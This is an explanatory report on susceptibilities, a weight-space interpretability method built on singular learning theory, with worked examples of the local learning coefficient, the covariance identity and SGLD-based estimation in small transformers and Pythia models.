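# Susceptibilities and Activation-Based Interpretability: Reading a Neural Network's Structure from Its Weights or Its Activations

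## Two places to look inside a network: its weights and its activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the function does well on a set of examples. Nobody decides what any single weight is for, so people can train a network that works while understanding very little about how it works. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how trained networks work.

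Activation-based methods record the values a network computes while it processes an input, and look for patterns in those values. Most well-known interpretability tools work this way. Weight-space methods instead change, sample or decompose the weights. Susceptibilities, a weight-space method, measure how a part of a trained network would respond if the training data shifted slightly. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced them for small language models. The work was done at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to AI safety.

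### Tokens and loss

A language model predicts how a text continues. A program first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be words, pieces of words, spaces or punctuation marks. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens, which Baker and colleagues reduced to 5,000 for their experiments.

Course slides from Stanford (2025) use the example "So long and thanks for all the". Given these words, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "fish", which anyone who knows Douglas Adams's novel will expect. The words so far are the context, usually written $x$, and the token that follows is the continuation, $y$.

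The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave "fish" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The model predicts the next token at every position in a text ("long" after "So", then "and" after "So long"), and training reduces the average loss over all these predictions. A susceptibility depends on how the loss on one token in one context changes relative to the average loss over the whole data distribution.

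### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for such models. Interpretability researchers mostly use the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic.

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text, so "thanks" and "the" in the example get different vectors. The vectors then go through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. This running total is called the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel through which later layers can use what earlier layers put in. A last step converts the final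 vector at "the" into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the computation in between. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes how much to take from each earlier position, then adds a transformed version of that information to the current one. Without heads, the model would have to predict the word after "the" from "the" alone, so it could learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Heads can bring information about "so long" and "thanks" to the last position, which makes "fish" a good prediction. MLP layers process each position separately, passing its vector through simple units called neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons in a layer as dimensions in the residual stream.

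In this report, a component is a chosen subset of the weights, such as those of one attention head or one MLP layer. The 3-million-parameter transformer that Baker and colleagues studied has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights, has sixteen layers, each with eight heads and one MLP. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) counts these as 144 components.

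### What stays fixed and what changes

The weights are fixed once training ends, so the model uses the same weights to process "So long and thanks for all the" and a page of contract law. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes anew for each input, including the contents of the residual stream, the outputs of heads, and the values of neurons. Changing "thanks" to "sorry" changes the activations from that word onwards.

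The methods use different data. A probe takes activations and a label for each input, such as whether the text is a farewell. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a large collection of activations without labels. A susceptibility takes losses, recorded as the weights move slightly away from their trained values. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the version for single tokens as a measure of how fluctuations in a component's behaviour covary with fluctuations in the prediction of one token in one context. The model still computes activations to produce those losses, but the method doesn't use them.

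### The loss landscape

Changing a network's weights and measuring the loss is like exploring a landscape. Each setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the average loss at that setting is the height of the ground. The map would be two-dimensional for a network with only two weights, but it has about a billion dimensions for Pythia-1B. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by estimating the downhill direction from a small batch of examples, taking a short step that way, and repeating.

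One can change a neural network's weights in many ways without changing what it computes, so the end of training is not like the single lowest point of a bowl. An attention head's choice of where to take information from depends on two of its weight matrices only through their product, so doubling the first and halving the second changes nothing. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, provided one rotates every matrix that interacts with it. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician gives the example of scaling up the weights into a neuron and scaling down the weights out of it, which also has no effect in many networks.

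Murfet calls such symmetries boring, with some reason. Every network of the same design has them, whatever it has learned, so they carry no information about a particular network. Hoogland (2025) describes a more interesting case, the dead neuron, in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. If a neuron's input never gets high enough to switch it on, its output is always zero, and the weights leading out of it could take any value without changing the network's output. This freedom exists only because the trained network doesn't use that neuron, so the shape of the flat region does carry some information about the solution.

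All this makes it hard to understand a network by inspecting its weights one at a time. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, points out that if a parameter has no unique role, checking its value cannot reveal whether the network learned what its designer intended. Measurements of the region around the trained weights avoid part of this problem because they show which changes to the weights matter, without requiring an interpretation of any single weight.

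However, two settings of the weights can have the same loss on the training data and still behave differently on other inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its main reason for studying internal structure, because tests on familiar data cannot tell such networks apart.

### The local learning coefficient

Much of classical statistics assumes that different parameters always give different predictions, and that any small change in the parameters shows up in the predictions. Models that satisfy both conditions are called regular. Neural networks satisfy neither, so they are singular. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over more than two decades to deal with such models.

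The natural measure of complexity for a regular model with $d$ parameters is $d/2$. Watanabe showed that in singular models the learning coefficient replaces $d/2$, and is smaller than it under ordinary choices of prior. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the version relevant here, which applies to the neighbourhood of one trained network.

The definition goes through volume. Start from a setting of the weights where the loss is at a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. Pick a tolerance $\epsilon$ and collect all the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. Call the volume of this set $V(\epsilon)$. As the tolerance goes to zero,

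$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (In some cases the full law has an extra logarithmic factor, which leaves the exponent alone.) A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there is a lot of room to move the weights without doing damage.

For example, suppose two components add $u$ and $v$ times the same signal to the residual stream, and the best total is zero. The excess loss is then $K(u,v) = (u+v)^2$, the example Ji and colleagues use. It is zero everywhere on the line $v = -u$, because the two contributions cancel.

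The data constrain only the sum of the two weights. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the condition $(u+v)^2 < \epsilon$ keeps $u+v$ between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which gives a strip of width $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ along the line $u+v=0$. Inside a circle of radius 1 the strip is about 2 units long, so its area is roughly $2\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. That is 0.28 for a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.028 for a tolerance of 0.0001. The area falls by a factor of 10 when the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, so the exponent is 1/2.

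It helps to put this next to the two examples that Lau and colleagues give, in the same notation.

| Excess loss | Settings with zero excess loss | Area scales as | LLC | Shrinkage when the tolerance falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | a single point | $\epsilon$ | 1 | 100-fold |
| $(u+v)^2$ | a line | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $u^2v^4$ | a cross | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | about 3-fold |

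In simple cases one can find the LLC by adding up a contribution from each direction. A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance contributes 1/2, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing. So a loss that is a sum of eight squares in ten variables has an LLC of 4, while a regular model with ten parameters would have an LLC of 5. This method fails for the last row of the table, where the perfect settings form two crossing lines. From the crossing point, one can move along either line without raising the loss, but not in both directions at once. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists self-crossing shapes among the forms a loss landscape can take, and they are why Watanabe's theory needs algebraic geometry.

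$\lambda$ is also the number of extra bits needed to say where the acceptable weights are when an already small tolerance is halved. This is one bit in the first row and half a bit in the second.

### Why the exponent matters for learning

The LLC has a role in learning as well as in geometry, at least when the learning is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of them as data arrive; the result is the posterior distribution. After $n$ examples, the posterior penalises a region of the landscape by approximately

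$$n \cdot \text{loss} + \lambda \log n$$

and favours the region with the smallest total. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw out the consequence. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy wins eventually, but with limited data a simpler and less accurate solution can come out ahead. Suppose one solution has a loss that is worse by 0.01 and an LLC that is lower by 10. Ignoring smaller terms in the formula, the posterior prefers it until about 9,100 examples have come in, and then switches to the other.

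Networks instead learn by SGD, which follows a single path through the loss landscape, and most of the theorems do not cover it. The theorems also assume that the loss is at a minimum, which a network at the end of training has usually not quite reached. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore measures volume by change in the network's predictions instead of by loss, so that the method also works far from a minimum.

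Still, the estimates have been reasonable in practice. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, a simplified type of network whose true LLC is known from theory. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, under various settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on new images. In most of these runs the training loss fell to about zero, so the LLC estimates showed differences between the networks that the training loss did not.

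### The hypothesis behind the programme

The LLC is one number for a whole network or for one component. Reading a network's structure from its landscape also requires assuming that structure in the data shapes the landscape, and that the landscape reflects the internal structure of the trained model. Hoogland presents this assumption as two hypotheses. "Structural Bayesianism" is the idea that the geometry around a trained network reflects the algorithms it has learned. The "S4 correspondence" is the longer chain from patterns in the data, through the landscape and the course of training, to the finished model. If this chain holds, one could work backwards along it, much as one can learn about a metal's crystal structure by striking it and listening to the sound.

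The training data directly affects the loss landscape, since the loss is an average over the data. Adding a thousand copies of a sentence to the training set makes the landscape steeper in the directions that spoil the prediction of that sentence. But the programme could still fail when it infers mechanisms from the landscape. Two quite different mechanisms might produce similar shapes, or the shape around a component might show how much the network depends on it but not what it does. Ji and colleagues note that geometric measurements cannot by themselves identify the computation behind a change in geometry.

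Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some early support from an experiment on transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in their input. One solution to this task generalises and another memorises. SGD first approached the generalising solution, which had the lower estimated LLC, and later settled on the memorising one, as the Bayesian formula would suggest. However, the experiment only concerns which solution a network reaches, and only in a toy setting. Murfet said in the 2024 interview that it was still unclear whether the theory's predicted jumps between solutions mattered for very large models.

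The papers on susceptibilities mostly start from the hypothesis. Baker and colleagues adopt it to organise their results, and *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) assumes that the local geometry of the landscape encodes internal structure. This is a reasonable way to build a method, but a result that looks interpretable is weak evidence for the hypothesis if we can interpret it only by assuming the hypothesis. A better test starts with a network in which someone has already found a mechanism by other means, such as removing heads one at a time, and checks whether measurements in weight space pick out the same heads.

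## What a susceptibility is and why it equals a covariance

Testing whether weight-space measurements pick out the right heads requires a number that depends on both the head and the kind of data. A susceptibility gives a head a separate value for each possible change to the data, whereas the local learning coefficient (LLC) gives it one value for the whole data distribution.

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes per unit of applied magnetic field, when the field is weak. For a neural network, the trained weights take the place of the material and a small change in the training data takes the place of the field.

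### The definition

Baker and colleagues use a local version of the Bayesian posterior over the weights $w$, which stays near the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right\}$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average loss on the data distribution $q$. The number of examples $n$ and the "inverse temperature" $\beta$ matter only through their product, and a larger $n\beta$ penalises loss more heavily. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the weights closer to $w^*$. Without the $\gamma$ term, the posterior would spread over every network of the same design that fits the data, but the aim is to study one of them.

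Now let $q'$ be some other data distribution, such as code from GitHub, and mix a little of it in:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

At $h = 0.01$, one example in a hundred comes from GitHub. Each value of $h$ has its own average loss $L^h(w)$, and therefore its own posterior.

The last ingredient is an observable $\phi(w)$, a number computed from the weights. Write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for its average under the posterior for $q_h$. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average starts to change as $h$ leaves zero, divided by $n\beta$:

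$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\,\Big|_{h=0}$$

A susceptibility describes an average over many networks near the trained one, and does not directly describe what would happen if training continued on the new mixture. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) draws this distinction to study continued training after a change to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

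### From a derivative to a covariance

We can estimate the derivative using only samples from the posterior for $q$. Computing it directly would also require sampling from the posterior for a slightly different mixture and subtracting two noisy averages that are almost equal, then repeating the process for every data shift of interest.

To see why, let $s_h(w) = \pi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}$, where $\pi(w)$ is the factor that keeps the weights near $w^*$. The posterior is proportional to $s_h$, so the average is a ratio of two integrals:

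$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{N(h)}{Z(h)}, \qquad N(h) = \int s_h\,\phi\,dw, \qquad Z(h) = \int s_h\,dw$$

The average loss on a mixture is the mixture of the average losses, so $L^h = (1-h)L + hL'$, where $L'$ is the average loss on $q'$. Its derivative with respect to $h$ is simply

$$\Delta L(w) = L'(w) - L(w)$$

Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$. At $h=0$ this gives

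$$N'(0) = -n\beta\,Z(0)\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle, \qquad Z'(0) = -n\beta\,Z(0)\,\langle\Delta L\rangle$$

where the averages on the right are now under the posterior for the original data. The quotient rule combines the two:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = \frac{N'(0)}{Z(0)} - \frac{N(0)\,Z'(0)}{Z(0)^2} = n\beta\,\langle\Delta L\rangle\,\langle\phi\rangle - n\beta\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$$

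The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the right-hand side is $-n\beta$ times the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$. Dividing by $n\beta$ leaves

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L]$$

The result is exact even when the loss landscape isn't bowl-shaped. The classical formula for this kind of response inverts the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Elliott and Murfet point out that this inverse doesn't exist when the landscape has flat directions, as it does for neural networks, but that the covariance is still well defined.

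It may seem odd that one can learn about a response to new data from fluctuations under the old data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains it as a reweighting of samples. Imagine a thousand slightly different copies of the network, drawn from the original posterior. Adding some GitHub code to the data changes how much each copy counts. Copies that do relatively well on GitHub count for more, and copies that do relatively badly count for less. If the copies that do badly on GitHub also tend to have a high $\phi$, then the average of $\phi$ falls. All one needs to know is whether $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ rise and fall together across the copies already in hand. (This only works for small shifts. After a large one, the copies that matter may be ones that the original posterior almost never produces.)

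Physicists know the identity as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet illustrate it with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. They took a 20 by 20 grid, put a wall down the middle with a gap of one site, and chose a single magnet in the left half. They drew 20,000 random configurations at each of several temperatures, with no magnetic field, and calculated the chosen magnet's covariance with the total magnetisation of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with its own half reached at least 25 times the covariance with the other half. So one could infer the wall from the covariances without looking at the grid.

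Near the critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the ratio dropped towards 1 and the wall no longer showed up. The choice of temperature therefore affects which structure the method can find. For a neural network, $n\beta$ takes the place of the inverse temperature.

### One component and one token

To study a component $C$, split the weights into those inside it, $v$, and all the others, $u$. Baker and colleagues define the component observable as

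$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big]$$

The delta function fixes every weight outside the component at its trained value, so $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss when only the component's weights move. Up to scaling, the average of $\phi_C$ is an estimate of the component's LLC, and the susceptibility is closely related to how fast that LLC changes as the data shift.

The data shift can be as narrow as one token $y$ in one context $x$. In that case $L'$ is just the loss on that token, $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y|x,w)$, and the per-token susceptibility is

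$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

These values are the building blocks for all the others. The loss on any distribution $q'$ is the average of $\ell_{xy}$ over $q'$, and a covariance with an average is the average of the covariances. So the susceptibility for a shift towards $q'$ is

$$\chi = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q'}\big[\chi_{xy}\big]$$

*Patterning* (2026) therefore describes the per-token susceptibility as a density. Averaging the per-token values over GitHub code, legal opinions or any other mixture gives the response to that mixture. The values average to zero over the training distribution ($q' = q$), because shifting the data towards itself changes nothing.

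To check that their estimates behave this way, Baker and colleagues estimated susceptibilities for whole datasets, using mixtures with 10% new data, and compared them with averages of per-token values for the same heads and datasets. Because of the 10% mixture, the per-token averages should be ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.79 and the correlation was 0.958. The identity is a theorem, so this agreement is mainly evidence that the sampling is reasonably consistent.

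The average can hide large per-token values that cancel out. For one head in the first layer, Baker and colleagues added up the positive and negative per-token values separately, on samples of about 163,000 tokens. On GitHub code, the totals were about 172,000 and −145,000. On ordinary web text, they were 128,000 and −130,000. The head's overall response to web text is therefore close to zero, even though its responses to individual tokens are nearly as strong as on code.

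### A network with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight $v$, with a trained value of 0 and an average loss of $50v^2$. (A constant can be added to any of the losses here without changing the result.) Take $n\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 300$. The posterior is then proportional to

$$\exp(-3\cdot 50v^2 - 150v^2) = \exp(-300v^2)$$

which is a normal distribution with variance $1/600$. The component is the whole network, so $\phi = 50v^2$.

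Let a third of the data be tokens of type A, with loss $150v^2$, and the rest be tokens of type B, whose loss doesn't depend on $v$. This gives the right average. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $v^2$ is $2\sigma^4$, or $1/180{,}000$ here. The two susceptibilities are

$$\chi_A = -\mathrm{Cov}[50v^2,\ 100v^2] = -\frac{5000}{180{,}000} \approx -0.028$$

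$$\chi_B = -\mathrm{Cov}[50v^2,\ -50v^2] = \frac{2500}{180{,}000} \approx +0.014$$

One third of the first plus two thirds of the second is zero, as required.

We can check $\chi_A$ against the original definition. With a fraction $h$ of extra A tokens, the average loss becomes $(50+100h)v^2$ and the variance of $v$ becomes $1/(600(1+h))$. The average of $\phi$ is $1/(12(1+h))$, which has a slope of $-1/12$ at $h=0$. Dividing by $n\beta = 3$ gives $-0.028$ again. More A tokens make the landscape steeper, so $v$ strays less from its trained value and the loss rises less on average. The linear approximation is fairly accurate for small shifts. At $h = 0.1$, it gives a fall of 0.0083 in the average of $\phi$, and the true fall is 0.0076.

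In this example, the pull towards the trained value provides half of the confinement of $v$. With $\gamma = 0$, the variance would double and $\chi_A$ would be $-0.11$, four times as large, for the same network and data. The numbers always depend on settings that the researcher chooses, such as $\gamma$.

Now change the loss on A tokens to $150v^2 + 10v$, and give B tokens a loss of $-5v$ so that the average stays at $50v^2$. The new term contributes

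$$-\mathrm{Cov}[50v^2,\ 10v] = -500\big(\langle v^3\rangle - \langle v^2\rangle\langle v\rangle\big) = 0$$

because $v$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. So $\chi_A$ doesn't change at all. This is despite the linear term having a larger effect on the token than the quadratic one: when $v$ moves by one standard deviation, about 0.04, the linear term changes the loss by 0.41 and the quadratic term by 0.25. With this observable and a quadratic average loss, only the curvature of a token's loss counts.

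Elliott and Murfet show that, in general, linear terms drop out to leading order when the average loss is exactly quadratic. They reappear when the loss has a cubic term, which makes it steeper on one side than on the other. Elliott and Murfet argue that the structure Baker and colleagues found is therefore direct evidence of cubic terms in real networks. That inference seems too quick, because A and B get different values even in the one-weight landscape, which has no cubic term.

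### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a per-token susceptibility. If it is negative, changes to the component that make the token less likely tend to increase the overall loss. This is what one would expect if the component helps to predict the token, and they call it expression. If it is positive, changes that make the token more likely tend to increase the overall loss. They call this suppression, since the component seems to be making the token less likely.

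Suppression is plausible, since other researchers have found attention heads that reduce the probability of copying an earlier word. The sign can also depend on context in a way that seems sensible. For one first-layer head, Baker and colleagues found that the token "to" had positive values in ordinary English sentences and negative values in commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language.

They apply this reading after standardising the values by subtracting each component's mean over all the sampled tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* also divides by each component's standard deviation, then subtracts each token's mean across components, which removes the response that all the components share.

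However, standardising makes the average token the zero point, so a positive value on its own shows only that the component supports this token less than it supports the average one. In the one-weight example, $v$ has no effect on B tokens, but their susceptibility of +0.014 would count as suppression. A token with loss $-50v^2$ would get +0.028. Only this second token fits the description of a component holding a token back, because it becomes more likely when $v$ moves in either direction.

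There is a further complication in networks with more than one component. The delta function in $\phi_C$ applies to only part of the calculation. Elliott and Murfet show that the quantity researchers estimate is

$$-\Big(\mathbb{E}_C[\phi\,\Delta L] - \mathbb{E}_C[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is now the rise in loss without the delta function, $\mathbb{E}_C$ is an average with only the component's weights moving, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ is an average with every weight moving. This isn't quite an ordinary covariance, and the difference can matter. Add a second weight $u$ to the example, outside the component, so that the average loss is $50v^2 + 50u^2$. Consider two tokens that both ignore $v$. If the first also ignores $u$, its susceptibility for the component $v$ is +0.007. If the second has a loss of $150u^2$, its susceptibility for the same component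 is +0.028. The whole difference comes from a weight that the component doesn't contain. Subtracting each token's mean across components should remove much of this effect, since the factor $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]$ is the same for every component.

It is not yet clear whether expression and suppression match anything researchers have found by other methods. Earlier work classified neurons as prediction or suppression neurons by multiplying out the weights to see which tokens a neuron's output directly makes more or less likely. Baker and colleagues made the analogous calculation for each attention head and compared the head's average direct effect on each token with the token's average susceptibility. They found no simple relation, with tiny correlations and slopes of inconsistent sign. The comparison was preliminary and rather crude, since averaging over contexts would blur cases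 like "to". Still, "expression" and "suppression" so far only name the sign of a covariance and have no established link to a mechanism.

### Which magnitudes are comparable

The scale of $h$ is arbitrary. If one shifts the data towards a blend of 90% original data and 10% GitHub code, instead of towards pure GitHub code, the direction of the change is the same but every susceptibility is a tenth as large. Similarly, a head may have a larger susceptibility to GitHub code than to web text because code differs more from the training data, so that each step in $h$ is a bigger change, and not because the head is more specialised in code. Baker and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons.

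Raw magnitudes are also hard to compare across components because the estimation procedure leaves out a factor that differs between components and that nobody computes in practice. Dividing by each component's standard deviation cancels this factor exactly, but also removes any real difference in how strongly the components respond. Only the pattern of relative values over tokens remains comparable.

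### Changing the observable

The covariance identity holds for any observable, so the same method works for other choices of $\phi$. If $\phi$ is the loss on another token, the susceptibility becomes a Bayesian influence function, which estimates how training examples affect particular predictions. Linear terms do contribute in this case. In the one-weight example, the covariance of $10v$ with itself is $100/600$, or about 0.17, much larger than either value calculated above.

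Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, use the loss on a whole dataset as the observable. One of the two systems they study is a 16 by 16 grid in which each site is occupied with probability $h$. They kept only the grids that percolate, those in which a connected cluster of occupied sites runs from the bottom to the top. They then trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict the sites one at a time. The training data covered $h$ from 0.35 to 0.6.

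Here $h$ is a physical property of the data, so a second dataset doesn't need to be mixed in. The susceptibility at a given $h$ measures how the average loss on grids of that density would change if the density increased slightly. It was negative below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. As training went on, it shrank towards zero at every density. Hitchcock and colleagues explain that the network first adapts to typical densities and then becomes calibrated over the full range. They note that this is not specific to percolation.

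To study percolation itself, they counted only the changes in loss at critical sites. A site is critical if it must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the sites the network has already processed. This restricted susceptibility was positive at every density and largest at low ones, which suggested that sparse grids are better for learning about percolation. They tested this by retraining the network on data weighted towards low or high densities and having each retrained version complete half-finished grids. The versions trained on sparser grids learned to produce tall connected clusters sooner.

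This is a good test because the susceptibilities led to a prediction about training that could have failed. It is less clear whether making the prediction requires susceptibilities. The ordinary loss and the size of its gradient did not point to sparse grids. But the dot product of two gradients, one for grids of a given density and one for critical sites, ranked the densities consistently throughout training, although it was messier and changed sign twice.

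The other system is a box of 64 particles that fall and collide, and the network predicts their state a short time later. There is no natural parameter to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues made one by giving each state $x$ a weight of $e^{h\psi(x)}$, where $\psi(x)$ is the total collision force. Raising $h$ therefore means more collisions. They compared two observables, the loss when all the network's weights can move and the loss when only the attention heads' weights can. This network can pass information between particles only through its attention heads, so it needs them to handle collisions.

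The heads-only susceptibility was positive early in training and turned negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell sharply. This means extra collisions went from increasing the expected loss to reducing it. The susceptibility for all the weights stayed flat. The two susceptibilities came from the same network and data shift, so a flat susceptibility is poor evidence that nothing has changed inside a network. Both systems are synthetic, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study how much their results depend on the sampler's settings.

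## Sampling nearby weights to estimate the covariance

A covariance is an average over many settings of the weights, and the local posterior of even a small network is too complicated to average over exactly. Researchers instead estimate the covariance with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. SGLD is gradient descent with random noise added to every step. The gradient moves the weights towards low loss, and the noise keeps them from settling there. Ideally, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

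### From trained weights to a susceptibility

A run starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\, g_t + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of text, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\eta_t$ contains one standard normal random number for each weight. The $\gamma$ term pulls the weights back towards their trained values. Each run is called a chain, and the weight settings the researcher records during it are called draws.

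The full procedure for one component is:

1. Run several chains in which only the component's weights move.
2. At each draw, record the average loss and the loss on every token of interest.
3. Run several more chains in which all the weights move, and record the same losses.
4. Combine the recorded losses into one number per token.

Recording the losses only requires running the model forwards, so we can use one set of draws for any number of tokens. But each new component needs new chains, and running them is the main use of compute in applying the method to larger models.

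### What the settings control

The one-weight network from the previous section shows how the step size affects the estimate. Its loss is $50v^2$, with $n\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 300$, so the bracket in the update is $600v$. With a step size of 0.001, each step multiplies $v$ by 0.7 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.032. The variance of $v$ settles at 0.00196, whereas the true posterior variance is 0.00167. The estimated susceptibility to A tokens is then −0.038 instead of −0.028.

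A step size of 0.00001 makes this error negligible, but each step multiplies $v$ by only 0.997, so the chain's position stays correlated with its earlier positions for hundreds of steps. With a step size above about 0.0067, each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges. A real network has both steep and flat directions, so a step size small enough for the steepest direction may make the chain move very slowly in the others.

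The table gives the published settings for the 3-million-parameter transformer of Baker and colleagues and for the Pythia models in *Towards Spectroscopy*.

| Setting | What it controls | 3M transformer | Pythia-14M to 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | pull towards the trained weights | 300 | 300 |
| $n\beta$ | how heavily the posterior penalises loss | 30 | 3 up to Pythia-160M, 10 for 410M and 1.4B |
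| Step size $\epsilon$ | speed and accuracy of each chain | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | noise in the gradient | 64 for whole datasets, 16 for single tokens | 16 |
| Chains | number of separate runs | 4 | 4 |
| Draws per chain | number of recorded settings | 200 for whole datasets, 100 for single tokens | 100 |
| Steps between draws | how much the weights change between draws | – | 55 to 200 |
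| RMSProp preconditioner | separate step size for each weight | no | yes |

These values of $n\beta$ are very low. The loss is an average per token, so $n\beta = 3$ gives the data as much influence as three tokens would have in ordinary Bayesian updating. If one setting of the weights has an average loss 0.1 higher than another, it is only about 26% less probable at $n\beta = 3$, compared with 95% at $n\beta = 30$.

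Elliott and Murfet cite a theorem that the estimated susceptibility converges to the true one as $n\beta$ goes to infinity. The theorem also assumes averages over the exact posterior, which SGLD only approximates. So it gives little assurance about a run with $n\beta = 3$ and a few hundred draws.

### Why the estimator needs two kinds of chain

Write $\phi(w)$ for the rise in average loss, $L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)$, and $d_{xy}(w)$ for the loss on the token minus the average loss. Let $w_t$ be the draws in which only the component moves and $w'_t$ the draws in which everything moves. The estimator of Baker and colleagues is

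$$\hat\chi^C_{xy} = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r} \phi(w_t)\,d_{xy}(w_t) \;+\; \Big[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r}\phi(w_t)\Big]\Big[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r} d_{xy}(w'_t)\Big]$$

which they then average over the chains.

The delta function in the component observable restricts any average containing that observable to movement of the component alone. But the derivation of the covariance formula also differentiates the normalising constant $Z(h)$, which is an integral over every weight and doesn't contain the observable. Differentiating $Z(h)$ produces the average of $d_{xy}$ over the unrestricted chain.

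The choice of chain can change the sign of the answer. Suppose three draws of the component raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The ordinary sample covariance is 0.0067, which would give a susceptibility of about −0.007. If the token's excess loss averages 1.3 in the unrestricted chain, the published estimator gives +0.033 instead. In general, it equals the ordinary version plus

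$$\bar\phi_C \times \big(\text{mean of } d_{xy} \text{ with all weights moving} - \text{mean of } d_{xy} \text{ with only } C \text{ moving}\big)$$

where $\bar\phi_C$ is the average rise in loss for the component.

The published version uses a baseline from the whole network. Using the ordinary covariance from the restricted chain alone would require only one kind of chain, but the result would be the exact response of a different model, in which the rest of the network is frozen.

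This baseline is the same for every component, but each component multiplies it by its own $\bar\phi_C$. Standardising the values therefore removes the baseline completely only if $\bar\phi_C$, measured in each component's standard deviations, is the same for all components. Sampling error in the baseline also shifts a token's raw values in the same direction for every component, so it can look like a shared response.

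### The RMSProp preconditioner

For the Pythia models, *Towards Spectroscopy* replaced the single step size with one for each weight, using a rule from the optimiser RMSProp. The sampler keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step size by its square root:

$$v_t = b\,v_{t-1} + (1-b)\,g_t^2, \qquad \epsilon_t = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{v_t} + a}$$

The constant $b$ sets how slowly the running average changes, and $a$ prevents division by very small numbers. Weights with larger gradients get smaller steps, which helps when some directions are steep and others are flat.

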